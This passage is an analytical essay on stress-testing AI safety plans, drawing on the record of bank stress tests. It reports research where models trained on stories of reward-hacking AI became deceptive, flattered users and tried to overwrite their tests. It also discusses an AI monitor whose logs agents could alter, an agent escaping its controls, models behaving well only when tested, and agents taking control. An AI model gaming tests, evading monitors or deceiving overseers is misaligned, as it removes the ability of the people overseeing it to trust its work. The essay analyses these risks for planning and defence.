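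### Resilience to what?

"No regret" policies still cost money, and a government can't afford all of them. A reverse stress test can help it choose among them, even if people disagree about how likely a scenario is.

Suppose a reverse stress test starts from a failure in which a person with little training has used AI to make a dangerous pathogen. Working backwards, the tester finds four ways that person could have got the AI's help. A thief might have stolen the model's weights, a company might have released them openly, the person might have got around the model's safeguards, or a foreign developer might have built an equivalent. Better security blocks only the theft, and a licensing rule blocks only the open release. Screening synthetic DNA orders helps in all four cases, so it looks worth adopting even though nobody has estimated how likely any of them is.

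Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that kind of screening. They also want trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defences. This is close to a reverse stress test, and so is their advice to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Their criticism of probabilities is an argument against using an extreme scenario to calculate how much to spend, but not against using one to find a weak point.

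A reverse test could still produce a result that Narayanan and Kapoor would dislike. The person in the example might have a machine at home that makes DNA, and so would not have to place an order that could be screened. If the tester found that no other defence worked either, withholding the model might be the only option left. Narayanan and Kapoor want restrictions to meet a higher standard when less burdensome alternatives exist, and a test can help establish whether any do.

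People who take superintelligence more seriously can give similar advice. *Radical Optionality* treats it as a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years. Because AI's abilities and risks are so uncertain, the paper recommends that governments build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios.

### The cost in attention

Even a well-run test of an extreme scenario takes up time that officials could spend on other problems, such as biased systems that deny people loans. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a focus on human extinction distracts from damage people can already observe. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power become far more important than catastrophic risks.

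Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence that public concern is not a fixed quantity. An agency's budget is more nearly fixed, however, and the experiments did not measure how officials spend their time.

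The best answer is to choose scenarios whose remedies also help with present harms. Incident reports and whistleblower protections are useful against both a biased hiring system and a stolen model. A test that can only lead to a precaution against superintelligence is much harder to justify, because that one danger is the only reason to run it.

### Helping attackers

An attacker can also learn what to do from a detailed scenario. A report that a developer's monitor fails in a particular way, and that nobody reviews its alerts at weekends, is as useful to an attacker as it is to the developer. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information that could help someone cause harm.

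Lawmakers have found it hard to decide which dangerous information to restrict. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have banned distributing any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Such a law wouldn't stop a well-meaning tester from publishing a dangerous report, so the tester has to decide what to leave out.

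Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish the details after the company has had time to fix it. AI testers could similarly announce at once that a stolen model would stay in use for three days, but withhold the reason until someone had fixed the problem. But outsiders can't judge whether a secret scenario is plausible, and a developer could call an embarrassing result dangerous to hide it. An independent reviewer with access to the full report would help with both problems.

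### Stories that models learn from

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI systems deceiving people and seizing power. Some researchers worry that models will learn from these stories that this is how an AI behaves. They can test this by changing a model's training data, whereas Kahn's critics had almost no way to test their fear that writing about nuclear war would make it seem normal.

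In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reading about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating at a task) changes a model's behaviour. They wrote two sets of artificial documents, one describing a Claude model that often cheats and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating to copy. They continued training models on one set or the other, then trained them further with rewards only for correctly formatted answers. Models that had read about the cheating Claude became more sycophantic and deceptive, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Training closer to what companies use removed the worst of this behaviour, although a slight tendency to chase rewards remained.

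A larger experiment followed in January 2026. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. The models behaved worse when the text included extra documents about misaligned AI, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

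The effect is real, at least in these models. But the researchers deliberately trained them on large amounts of such text, and a few dozen published stress tests would add little to what the internet already contains about robots that kill people. Developers can also filter the reports out of their training data, or add more text about AI systems that behave well, which worked very well in the 2026 experiment. Banning people from writing scenarios would give up the benefits of those scenarios for very little gain.

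A more practical reason to keep some scenarios private is that a model trained on a published test may recognise it and behave well only because it is being tested. Testers can publish old scenarios and hold back the ones they still use, as examiners do with exam papers.

### When a pass reassures too much

A developer that passes a severe test may become less careful, and so may its regulators and customers. Sunstein argues that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and lose interest in the remaining risk once something seems safe. He cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Someone who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime faces a total risk of about 1 in 100. Similarly, a safeguard that fails once in 4 million requests would fail about 25 times a day in a model that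 handled 100 million requests a day.

People will also pay more to eliminate a small risk than to reduce a larger risk by the same amount. A developer would therefore benefit from an official pass that seemed to offer certainty, and would have a strong reason to press for a test it could pass.

This objection is strongest against tests that end in a simple pass or fail. Testers can weaken it by reporting how much protection was left at the end and which dangers the scenario omitted. A developer cannot pass a reverse stress test in the ordinary sense, because the test always ends in failure. The closest it can come to passing is to report that only an absurd chain of events could defeat its plan. A regulator should be suspicious of such a report, because a tester with too little imagination would write the same thing.

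## Can plausibility be judged without a historical record?

A developer that says only an absurd chain of events could defeat its plan is relying on its own judgment of what is absurd. If a bank said this, economists could compare its scenarios with past recessions and point out that unemployment has risen as fast as those scenarios assume. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, so people who want extreme scenarios tested and people who distrust such scenarios can each call the other side's stories implausible, with no historical evidence to settle the dispute.

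Some officials set numerical limits anyway. The British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). For AI, a probability limit shifts the disagreement to the probability estimate, which someone still has to supply.

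### One scenario and four tests

Suppose an AI developer uses thousands of AI agents in its research to write code, run experiments and summarise the results, while another AI system monitors them. The summaries become unreliable, and nobody at the company notices for six months. Some of the flawed work is safety research, which the company uses to train and test its next model. Is this scenario plausible enough to plan for?

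A tester who wanted a historical percentile, as bank supervisors do, would have to compare this lapse with earlier ones, and the result would depend on which ones counted as similar. In July 2026, an agent escaped its developer's controls and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has reported six months of bad research that went unnoticed, but the record would not include such a lapse if nobody ever discovered it.

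A short record also proves little. Five developers might each use such agents for two years without a known lapse. Even if the true chance of a lapse were 26% a year for each developer, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in ten developer-years (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). History is more useful for judging single steps. For example, the company could plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the monitor misses.

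McNamara's planning suggests instead limiting scenarios to what is technically feasible before the planner could respond. If the company needs a year to build an independent monitor and hire people to check experiments, the tester asks whether the agents' work could outgrow the present checks within a year. It probably could. Anthropic already expects that AI may do much of the research behind its own risk assessments. Sensibly, this limit requires slow organisations to consider more scenarios than fast ones. But many things are feasible that nobody would do, so McNamara also had to judge what the Soviet Union was likely to want. Similarly, the agents' ability to deliberately falsify their summaries doesn't settle whether they would.

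Under the causal path test, the tester writes out every step and supports each with an observation or an argument. In this case, the steps are that the agents run most of the experiments, people read summaries instead of raw results, the monitor has the same blind spots as the agents, no outside check exposes the errors, and the flawed research affects the next model. A visitor to the company could confirm the first two steps. The third needs an argument, perhaps that the monitor and the agents are copies of the same model.

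The last option is to ignore plausibility and ask only whether studying the scenario could change a decision. The scenario here passes this test, because the company might respond by having people repeat a random sample of experiments, using a monitor from another developer, or practising working for a week without the agents. But the same precautions would help if aliens had taken over the agents, so the tester needs some other reason to exclude that scenario. The test can also wrongly exclude a disaster that no precaution could prevent, because studying it may seem pointless. If the company is willing to consider not running the agents at all, finding out that no precaution would work would be the most useful result.

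The tests disagree more as the scenario becomes more extreme:

| Test | Summaries are unreliable for a week | They are unreliable for six months, and the errors reach the next model | The agents permanently take control from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical percentile | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Feasible within the response time | Include | Include | Depends on how fast AI improves |
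| Complete causal path | Include | Include if every step has support | Exclude until someone supports the later steps |
| Decision usefulness alone | Include, though there is less to gain | Include | Include if not running the agents is an option |

The causal path is probably the best requirement for admitting a scenario, because a critic can challenge it one step at a time. The tester can then use the response time to decide how far ahead to look, and usefulness to decide which of the remaining scenarios deserve the most work.

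### Writing out the path

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have formal methods for judging how plausible an accident is when it has no historical record. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how to adapt these methods to AI. They divide the work into scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which judges how likely and how harmful each scenario is. In their view, developers mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate.

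An event tree runs forwards. It might start with the monitor missing an error and then branch according to whether a reviewer catches it, whether it reaches the next model, and whether the company can undo the damage. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure, much like a reverse stress test, and uses AND and OR to show which causes are enough to produce it. For the six-month lapse, a simple fault tree would be:

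- The errors go unnoticed if the monitor misses them AND the human reviewers miss them.
- The monitor misses them if it has the agents' blind spots OR the agents can alter its logs.
- The reviewers miss them if they have too much to read OR they see only what the monitor flags.

The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that produce the failure, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Here there are four, each combining one monitor problem with one reviewer problem. But if reviewers normally see only what the monitor flags, the reviewer problem is always present, and either monitor problem can cause the failure on its own. In that case, the company can learn before anyone estimates a probability that it has only one safeguard instead of the two it thought it had.

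Estimating the probability of the whole path is much harder. If an expert gives each step of a six-step path a 90% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole path has a 53% chance. If another expert gives each step 50%, the whole path has a 1.6% chance. Neither estimate is outlandish for a single step, but the totals differ by a factor of 34.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where twenty-two experts discussed such problems. They had no agreed way to represent a path, and groups that model the same scenario differently may struggle to compare their results. Most current risk models assume that their uncertain quantities are independent. This is rarely justified; for example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections quickly becomes unmanageable, since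 five quantities have 10 pairs and ten have 45.

There is also no good way to check the answers, because AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. These risk models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of their estimates are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to choose between precautions, but a developer can't use it to show that an AI model is safe.

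Researchers fill the gaps with expert judgment. Few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons, so some researchers use language models to simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular. It would be especially circular in the research-agent scenario, where the company would be asking an AI system whether the company could still trust its AI systems.

They are more hopeful about rankings. Two models may disagree widely about the expected damage but agree that one precaution is better than another.

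In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the causal path standard to the most extreme outcomes and decline to give a probability for any of them. They insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. The claim that a failure could spread worldwide is much weaker than the claim that humanity could never recover from it. An account of extinction must also explain why people scattered across the world, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive.

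They are equally strict about AI research. They distinguish three claims: that AI helps researchers, that better AI makes this help more valuable, and that AI could keep improving itself with little human direction. They consider only the first established, and only in particular settings. They also compare the time between important changes in AI with the time needed to respond, as McNamara did with weapons. But they argue that even if changes come faster than responses, existing restrictions may cover the new behaviour, or the company may be able to delay deployment.

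This standard is a good defence against vague stories, but it has two weaknesses. First, a path may be incomplete only because nobody has done the research, which is no evidence that it is safe. Second, people often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less likely. A vivid account of all five steps shows that the scenario is coherent, which is what plausibility means here, but it is easy to mistake that coherence for evidence that the scenario is likely.

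### When the experts are wrong in the same direction

If neither history nor a model can set the limit, experts could judge which scenarios are too far-fetched, but their recent record on AI is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, like a Millennium Prize problem | Around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
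| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd himself) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, made some of the least accurate forecasts. Alexander (2026) adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at 5%. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to chance.

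Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Todd found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and he may have overestimated revenue himself. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. These forecasts were also about abilities and sales rather than danger. An AI system that is unexpectedly good at maths is not necessarily more dangerous than expected, and experts can also exaggerate a threat, as American intelligence agencies did with Soviet missiles in 1957. The record is therefore a reason to distrust anyone who excludes a scenario because AI won't be capable of it for years, but not a reason to raise every estimate of catastrophe.

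The British two-year limit shows the problem. In December 2024, an official considering a scenario that needed AI capable of solving a famous open problem could have asked researchers when that would be possible, been told "about 2054", and left the scenario out. AI had the ability 21 months later, within the two-year limit.

A limit based on probability has the same weakness. Suppose officials exclude any scenario that experts give less than a 2% chance, and the experts understate the odds by a factor of five. The officials would then exclude scenarios with a true chance of up to about 9%. Consulting more experts wouldn't help much if they all made the same mistake. A long list of scenarios wouldn't help much either, because one bad forecast about hacking could remove every scenario that depends on it.

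A better rule would let experts add scenarios to a test but remove one only if they can identify a step in it that would not work. This would admit some scenarios that never happen. That does little harm if the purpose is to find weak points, but the rule would be a bad way to decide which models to ban.

AI forecasters may eventually help. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they too have underestimated AI progress. About a year earlier, they were also much worse at conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened and which make up almost all of a stress test.

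### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the odds

Robust decision making was designed for cases like this. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) says deep uncertainty occurs when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Lempert's *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) explains that the method uses computers to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

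RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a four-step cycle. The people involved first list their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option in many possible futures. Next they search the results for the conditions in which an option fails. Finally, they compare the options' strengths and costs, and if none is good enough, they design a better one and start again.

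In 2012, RAND researchers helped the US Bureau of Reclamation use the method to study the next 50 years of the Colorado River Basin, as Scientia's *Robert Lempert* (2018) describes. Nobody could say how much a warmer climate would reduce the river's flow. The researchers found that water deliveries were most at risk when average flow fell below its historical level and a long drought also occurred. Water managers can measure both conditions, so they can watch for them without first agreeing how likely they are. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the mix of munitions the US military should buy.

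In an invented example, the developer from the earlier scenario has three ways to oversee its research agents. The table shows how many months of progress the developer would lose with each, including time spent redoing work. Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the same future.

| Plan | Reliable monitor, slow progress | Reliable monitor, fast progress | Unreliable monitor, slow progress | Unreliable monitor, fast progress | Largest regret |
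| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI monitor | 0 | 0 | 12 | 40 | 31 |
| Monitor plus independent checks | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Limit agents to work that people can check | 5 | 14 | 5 | 14 | 14 |

The independent checks are best in only two of the four futures, but they are never more than three months worse than the best plan. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, their expected result is better than the single monitor's whenever the chance of an unreliable monitor is above about 11%. An engineer who puts that chance at 30% and a critic who puts it at 80% can therefore choose the same plan without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 5% would still favor a different plan.

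Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, used robust decision making on AI policy, though not on catastrophe. He simulated 81 packages of automation incentives across thousands of futures, varying how quickly automation spreads and how much it raises productivity. All the best packages included strong incentives to improve processes that are already automated. Whether governments should also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks are to automate and how fast automation spreads by itself. He measures robustness as the share of simulated futures in which a policy reaches its goal. A policy that succeeds in 80% of them doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of success, because nobody has established that the simulated futures are equally likely.

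Mengesha had recommended robust decision making for AI safety policies, and in August 2026 he and four co-authors applied its principles to AI crises. They collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They asked which government capabilities would help in each one, whether a government could improvise them in time, and whether anything could replace them.

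Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of the scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might still fail. These results are early, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. But the exercise shows that people can compare preparations without agreeing on how likely any scenario is.

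### Who chooses the futures?

Mengesha and colleagues gave every scenario the same weight, but they acknowledge that this is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden weighting. For example, across the four futures in the table, the developer loses an average of 13 months with the single monitor and 4.5 with the independent checks. Suppose an analyst instead uses 20 futures, of which 18 have a reliable monitor, with fast progress in half of each group. The average loss falls to 2.6 months with the monitor and 2.9 with the checks, so the monitor looks better. The analyst has in effect assumed a 90% chance that the monitor works, without stating a probability.

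The US government once used 15 scenarios for national emergency planning. Twelve of them were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards responding to terrorist attacks.

Comparing plans by their largest regret avoids this problem, because adding more copies of a future makes no difference, but a single extreme future can change the result. Suppose someone adds a future in which a rival exploits the developer's delay, and the developer would lose 35 months with the independent checks, even more with the limit on agents, and none with the single monitor. The single monitor's largest regret would then be the smallest of any plan's. The developer has to judge whether that future is plausible before deciding whether it belongs in the set.

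Mengesha and colleagues tried to limit their discretion by choosing three yes-or-no features for each type of crisis in advance and looking for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI had already begun to improve itself. This method makes it harder to fill a list with variations on a favourite story, and it lets critics see which features the team considered important. But when more than one scenario fitted a combination, the team picked the more severe one, and its scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. Sytsma's thousands of futures all come from one economic model, so none of them can include anything the model leaves out.

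## Have stress tests found weaknesses before real failures?

The results of bank stress tests also depend on what the models leave out, but anyone can check them against what happened later. Supervisors have relied on these tests for more than twenty years, and some institutions that passed have since collapsed.

A stress test can miss a coming failure because its scenario omits the shock that later occurs, or because its model underestimates the losses from a shock the scenario includes. Testers can also find a weakness that nobody acts on. These problems need different remedies, since a harsher scenario won't correct an outdated model, and neither a harsher scenario nor a better model will make a supervisor act on the results.

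### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. In 1992 Congress gave them a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base part of their capital requirements on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build one. When the test came into force in 2002, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that if the companies met its standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

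Both companies reported far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, through June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered ordinary 30-year mortgages to find out what had gone wrong.

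OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. The errors were small until 2006, but in the crisis, defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The researchers ran the model on the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so the house-price scenario can't explain this gap.

The cause was a change in lending. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. When the researchers re-estimated the model every quarter, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. When they also added credit scores, loan paperwork and local unemployment, the test would have exposed a shortage of capital about a year before the old model did.

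The scenario was too mild as well. OFHEO took its house-price path from Texas and three neighbouring states in 1984–93. Prices fell 11% in the scenario, compared with 18% nationally in the crisis. They also rose for the first ten quarters, the period when new loans become increasingly likely to default. With the real path and the updated model, the test would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. But nobody knew the real path in 2006, so the result from updating the model alone is better evidence of what OFHEO could have caught.

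Frame and colleagues don't consider the mild scenario proof of a bad test, since a regulator that demanded enough capital to survive any imaginable crash might do more harm than good. The outdated model is harder to excuse, but they suggest it was hard to update because the law made OFHEO publish all of it, down to the individual parameters, so any change meant a cumbersome public process. The Federal Reserve's new practice of inviting comments on its models every year could slow updates in the same way, or give critics a regular chance to point out what is out of date.

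The test also covered only mortgages the companies already had, and the loans that contributed most to their failure were made in 2007 and 2008. An AI developer that tests its safety plan only against its current models could similarly miss a danger that comes from its next one.

### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

In July 2010, with investors worried that some euro area governments might not repay their debts, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Analysts had expected up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*.

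The scenario left out a government default, which investors feared most. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) explains that banks had to write down the government bonds they held for trading, but not the much larger amounts they held outside their trading books. Bank of Ireland passed with €933 million to spare and Allied Irish Banks with €352 million. Four months later, both were waiting for bailouts, as the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported.

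Ireland then ran a tougher test in early 2011 and ordered its banks to raise €24 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Irish banks pass tests but markets unlikely to be moved*. The crisis had deepened since the first test, but hardly enough to explain the difference in results. Much of the weakness the first test missed was probably already detectable.

The new European Banking Authority (EBA) repeated the European test in 2011 with a deeper recession, higher borrowing costs for banks and some losses on government bonds. Eight of the 90 banks with published results fell below the pass mark of 5%, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU bodies, later listed banks that had passed and then needed help:

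| Bank | Capital ratio after the 2011 scenario | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dexia (Belgium and France) | 10.4% | In October 2011, three governments agreed to break it up and guarantee up to €90 billion of its funding |
| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% | In May 2012, Spain nationalised it, and it asked for €19 billion |
| SNS Bank (Netherlands) | 7% | In early 2013, the government nationalised it after heavy property losses |
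| NLB and NKBM (Slovenia) | Above 5% | At the end of 2013, the government put in €2.4 billion |

Dexia had looked like one of the safest banks in Europe. Its capital ratio fell only from 12.1% to 10.4% in the scenario, as FIRSTonline, an Italian business site, noted, but the bank came close to collapse less than twelve weeks after the results. Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported the European Commission's defence that the market for government debt had worsened since July. That is a poor defence, because the test was supposed to show what would happen if conditions got worse. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that the test had not reassured investors, especially because of how it treated government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. The test also ignored liquidity,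 meaning whether a bank can find cash when lenders and depositors want their money back, and Dexia depended heavily on short-term borrowing.

Bankia's problem was bad data. It first reported a profit of €309 million for 2011, then revised this to a loss of €4.3 billion. The EBA's test started from the banks' own accounts, and nobody checked whether their loans were worth what they claimed. The banks also calculated their own results. The EBA had five employees and ten borrowed experts to review the figures within a four-month exercise, and it had no direct access to the banks. In 2012, consultants working for the Spanish authorities estimated that Spain's banks alone might need close to €60 billion in a severe recession. Making a scenario more severe can't make up for false starting figures, and a stress test of an AI developer would have the same problem if the developer supplied its own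 unchecked figures on how well its safeguards work.

The 2011 test was more useful than its small shortfall suggests. With the capital they held at the end of 2010, 20 banks would have failed, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. Banks raised about €50 billion between January and April, after the EBA had announced the test, according to Credit Writedowns' *2011 EU wide stress test results* (2011). A third of that came from governments, and banks might have raised some of it anyway. But a bank that raises capital because it expects to fail becomes safer, even though the results don't count it as a failure.

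Later European tests still had gaps. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) criticised the 2018 test for leaving out certain risky banks. EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble* reported that the 2018 test's shocks were also milder than those of the 2008 crisis.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. It had taken deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

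SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023), though people often cite the bank as a failure of that test. The Fed tested only banks with average assets of at least $100 billion, and only after a phase-in of two to three years. SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and reached the threshold at the end of 2021, according to Fortune (2023). Its first test was due in 2024. The Federal Reserve found in its review of the collapse that the first test would have come in 2020 without the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. A similar phase-in for AI developers would last several generations of models.

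The economist Dean Baker, writing for CEPR (2023), concluded that the Fed might well have missed SVB's problem even if it had tested the bank. In the Fed's severe scenarios from 2019 to 2023, short-term interest rates either fell to almost zero or stayed there. They also fell in nearly all earlier severe scenarios, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015, according to CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023). Falling rates push bond prices up, so these scenarios would have made SVB's bonds look like a strength.

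Even a scenario with rising interest rates might not have revealed SVB's weakness. Banks of its size could leave unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital ratios. SVB reported a CET1 ratio of 12.1% at the end of 2022. Counting the losses on bonds it classed as available for sale would have lowered this only to 10.4%. But SVB had roughly another $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, which was more than its $13.7 billion of CET1 capital. To find the danger, the Fed would have had to assume that depositors might leave and force the bank to sell those bonds too.

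Silicon Valley Bank's own staff tested whether it would have enough cash if depositors left, and from July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed those tests. Managers set out to arrange more funding but were slow to do it. They also switched to less cautious assumptions, which made the results look better. Fed supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as an "operational" matter, although the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led them to order immediate action. They spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement covering this and other weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

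SVB's failure is an example of all three faults. The Fed's scenarios lacked the shock that hurt the bank, and the capital rules hid much of the damage. But SVB's own test had revealed a weakness eight months before the bank failed, and no one needed to predict interest rates to act on it.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023) already included an experimental market shock with higher inflation for eight of the largest banks, though the result did not affect their capital requirements. In the main scenario, short-term rates still fell to near zero, and all 23 banks finished well above the minimum capital requirement that June. Greg Feldberg, a financial stability expert, told Congress that he and his colleagues at the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, had recommended about a decade earlier that the tests use several scenarios. Feldberg (2024) argued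 that crises tend to come from unexpected places.

### The American test of 2009

The best-known success came during the financial crisis in early 2009, when investors did not know which large American banks were solvent. Regulators tested the 19 largest to see whether they needed more capital, which the banks could raise privately or get from the government, according to a 2010 review by the congressional auditor, GAO.

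The results, published on 7 May, showed that the banks could lose up to $599 billion and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, according to headlines collected by beSpacific. Nine of the ten raised the money without further government help. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, got more money from the Treasury. Regulators could publish bad news because public money was available to any bank that investors refused to fund.

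The scenario in the 2009 US bank stress test was not especially harsh. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%. The European tests that followed also published results for each bank, but the European Court of Auditors noted that in 2011 the EU had no common fund ready to cover the capital shortfalls its test found.

Economists have used event studies to test whether investors learn anything from stress test results. An event study compares how a share price moves around an announcement with how it would normally move, given the rest of the market. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied the 2009 test and found that investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. A bank's shares did worse when its capital gap was larger than investors had expected. Mark Flannery,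 Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied the Fed's tests up to 2015 and also found unusual price movements and trading around the announcements, especially for riskier banks.

These studies are good evidence that investors learned something from the tests, but not that the information was accurate. Allied Irish Banks' shares rose by as much as 5.4% after it passed the 2010 test, according to The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests*. Four months later, the bank was waiting for a bailout. In 2009, investors may have been reacting partly to the government's promise of support.

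### Failures that never happened

Nobody can list the bank failures that stress tests prevented. Suppose ten banks are dangerously weak. The testers catch eight, which raise capital and survive the next recession, and miss two, which collapse. The public sees two failures, both at banks that had passed. If the testers had caught none, the public would see ten failures, all at banks that had passed.

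So the fact that every failed bank had passed the test proves little. Judging the test would require knowing how many banks would have failed without it. Supporters face the same problem, because some of the eight might have survived without raising capital.

Researchers have therefore compared the observable behavior of tested banks with that of similar untested banks. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested American banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. In 2020, Kristle Cortés and colleagues found a similar fall in lending to risky small businesses. Total credit did not fall, however, because smaller, untested banks took over some of the lending.

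Christoffer Kok and colleagues used confidential data from Europe's 2016 stress test. They found that banks that took part later reduced their credit risk compared with banks that did not, and that the effect was stronger where supervisors had questioned the bank more intensively. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from supervisors and banks arguing over the banks' figures, whatever the scenario. This is probably the most encouraging finding for anyone who wants to test AI developers, because that benefit does not depend on guessing the next crisis correctly.

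None of these studies is a true experiment. Tested banks are larger than untested ones, and regulators changed many other rules in the same years. Some risk may also have moved to lenders that nobody tests. The studies show that stress tests probably make the tested banks more cautious, but not how many failures that has prevented.

### Do banks now pass too easily?

In February 2026, David Aikman argued that bank stress tests had become predictable and too reassuring. In the Bank of England's 2021 test, an extraordinarily large world recession lowered the major British banks' combined capital ratio by only five to six percentage points.

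In his Systemic Risk Centre article, Aikman compares this result with an estimate based on share prices, which implied that the banks would be £50–60 billion short of capital in a severe crisis. He also points to 2020, when a real shock of similar size struck and markets became stable again only after central banks intervened on a huge scale. The Bank of England's tests assume that banks in trouble will cut dividends, but during the pandemic it felt the need to restrict them itself.

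An institution that does not supervise the banks may be freer to report bad news. In October 2020 the International Monetary Fund ran its own test and found that about 30% of the world's most important banks would have CET1 ratios below 8%. The Bank of England reported weaknesses at three banks in 2016, but it described its 2021 test as a "cross-check" on its existing judgment that the system was resilient.

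There is also some evidence that American stress tests are predictable. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the Fed's 2013 and 2014 tests and found that banks' projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone who had read the first year's results could have guessed most of the second year's.

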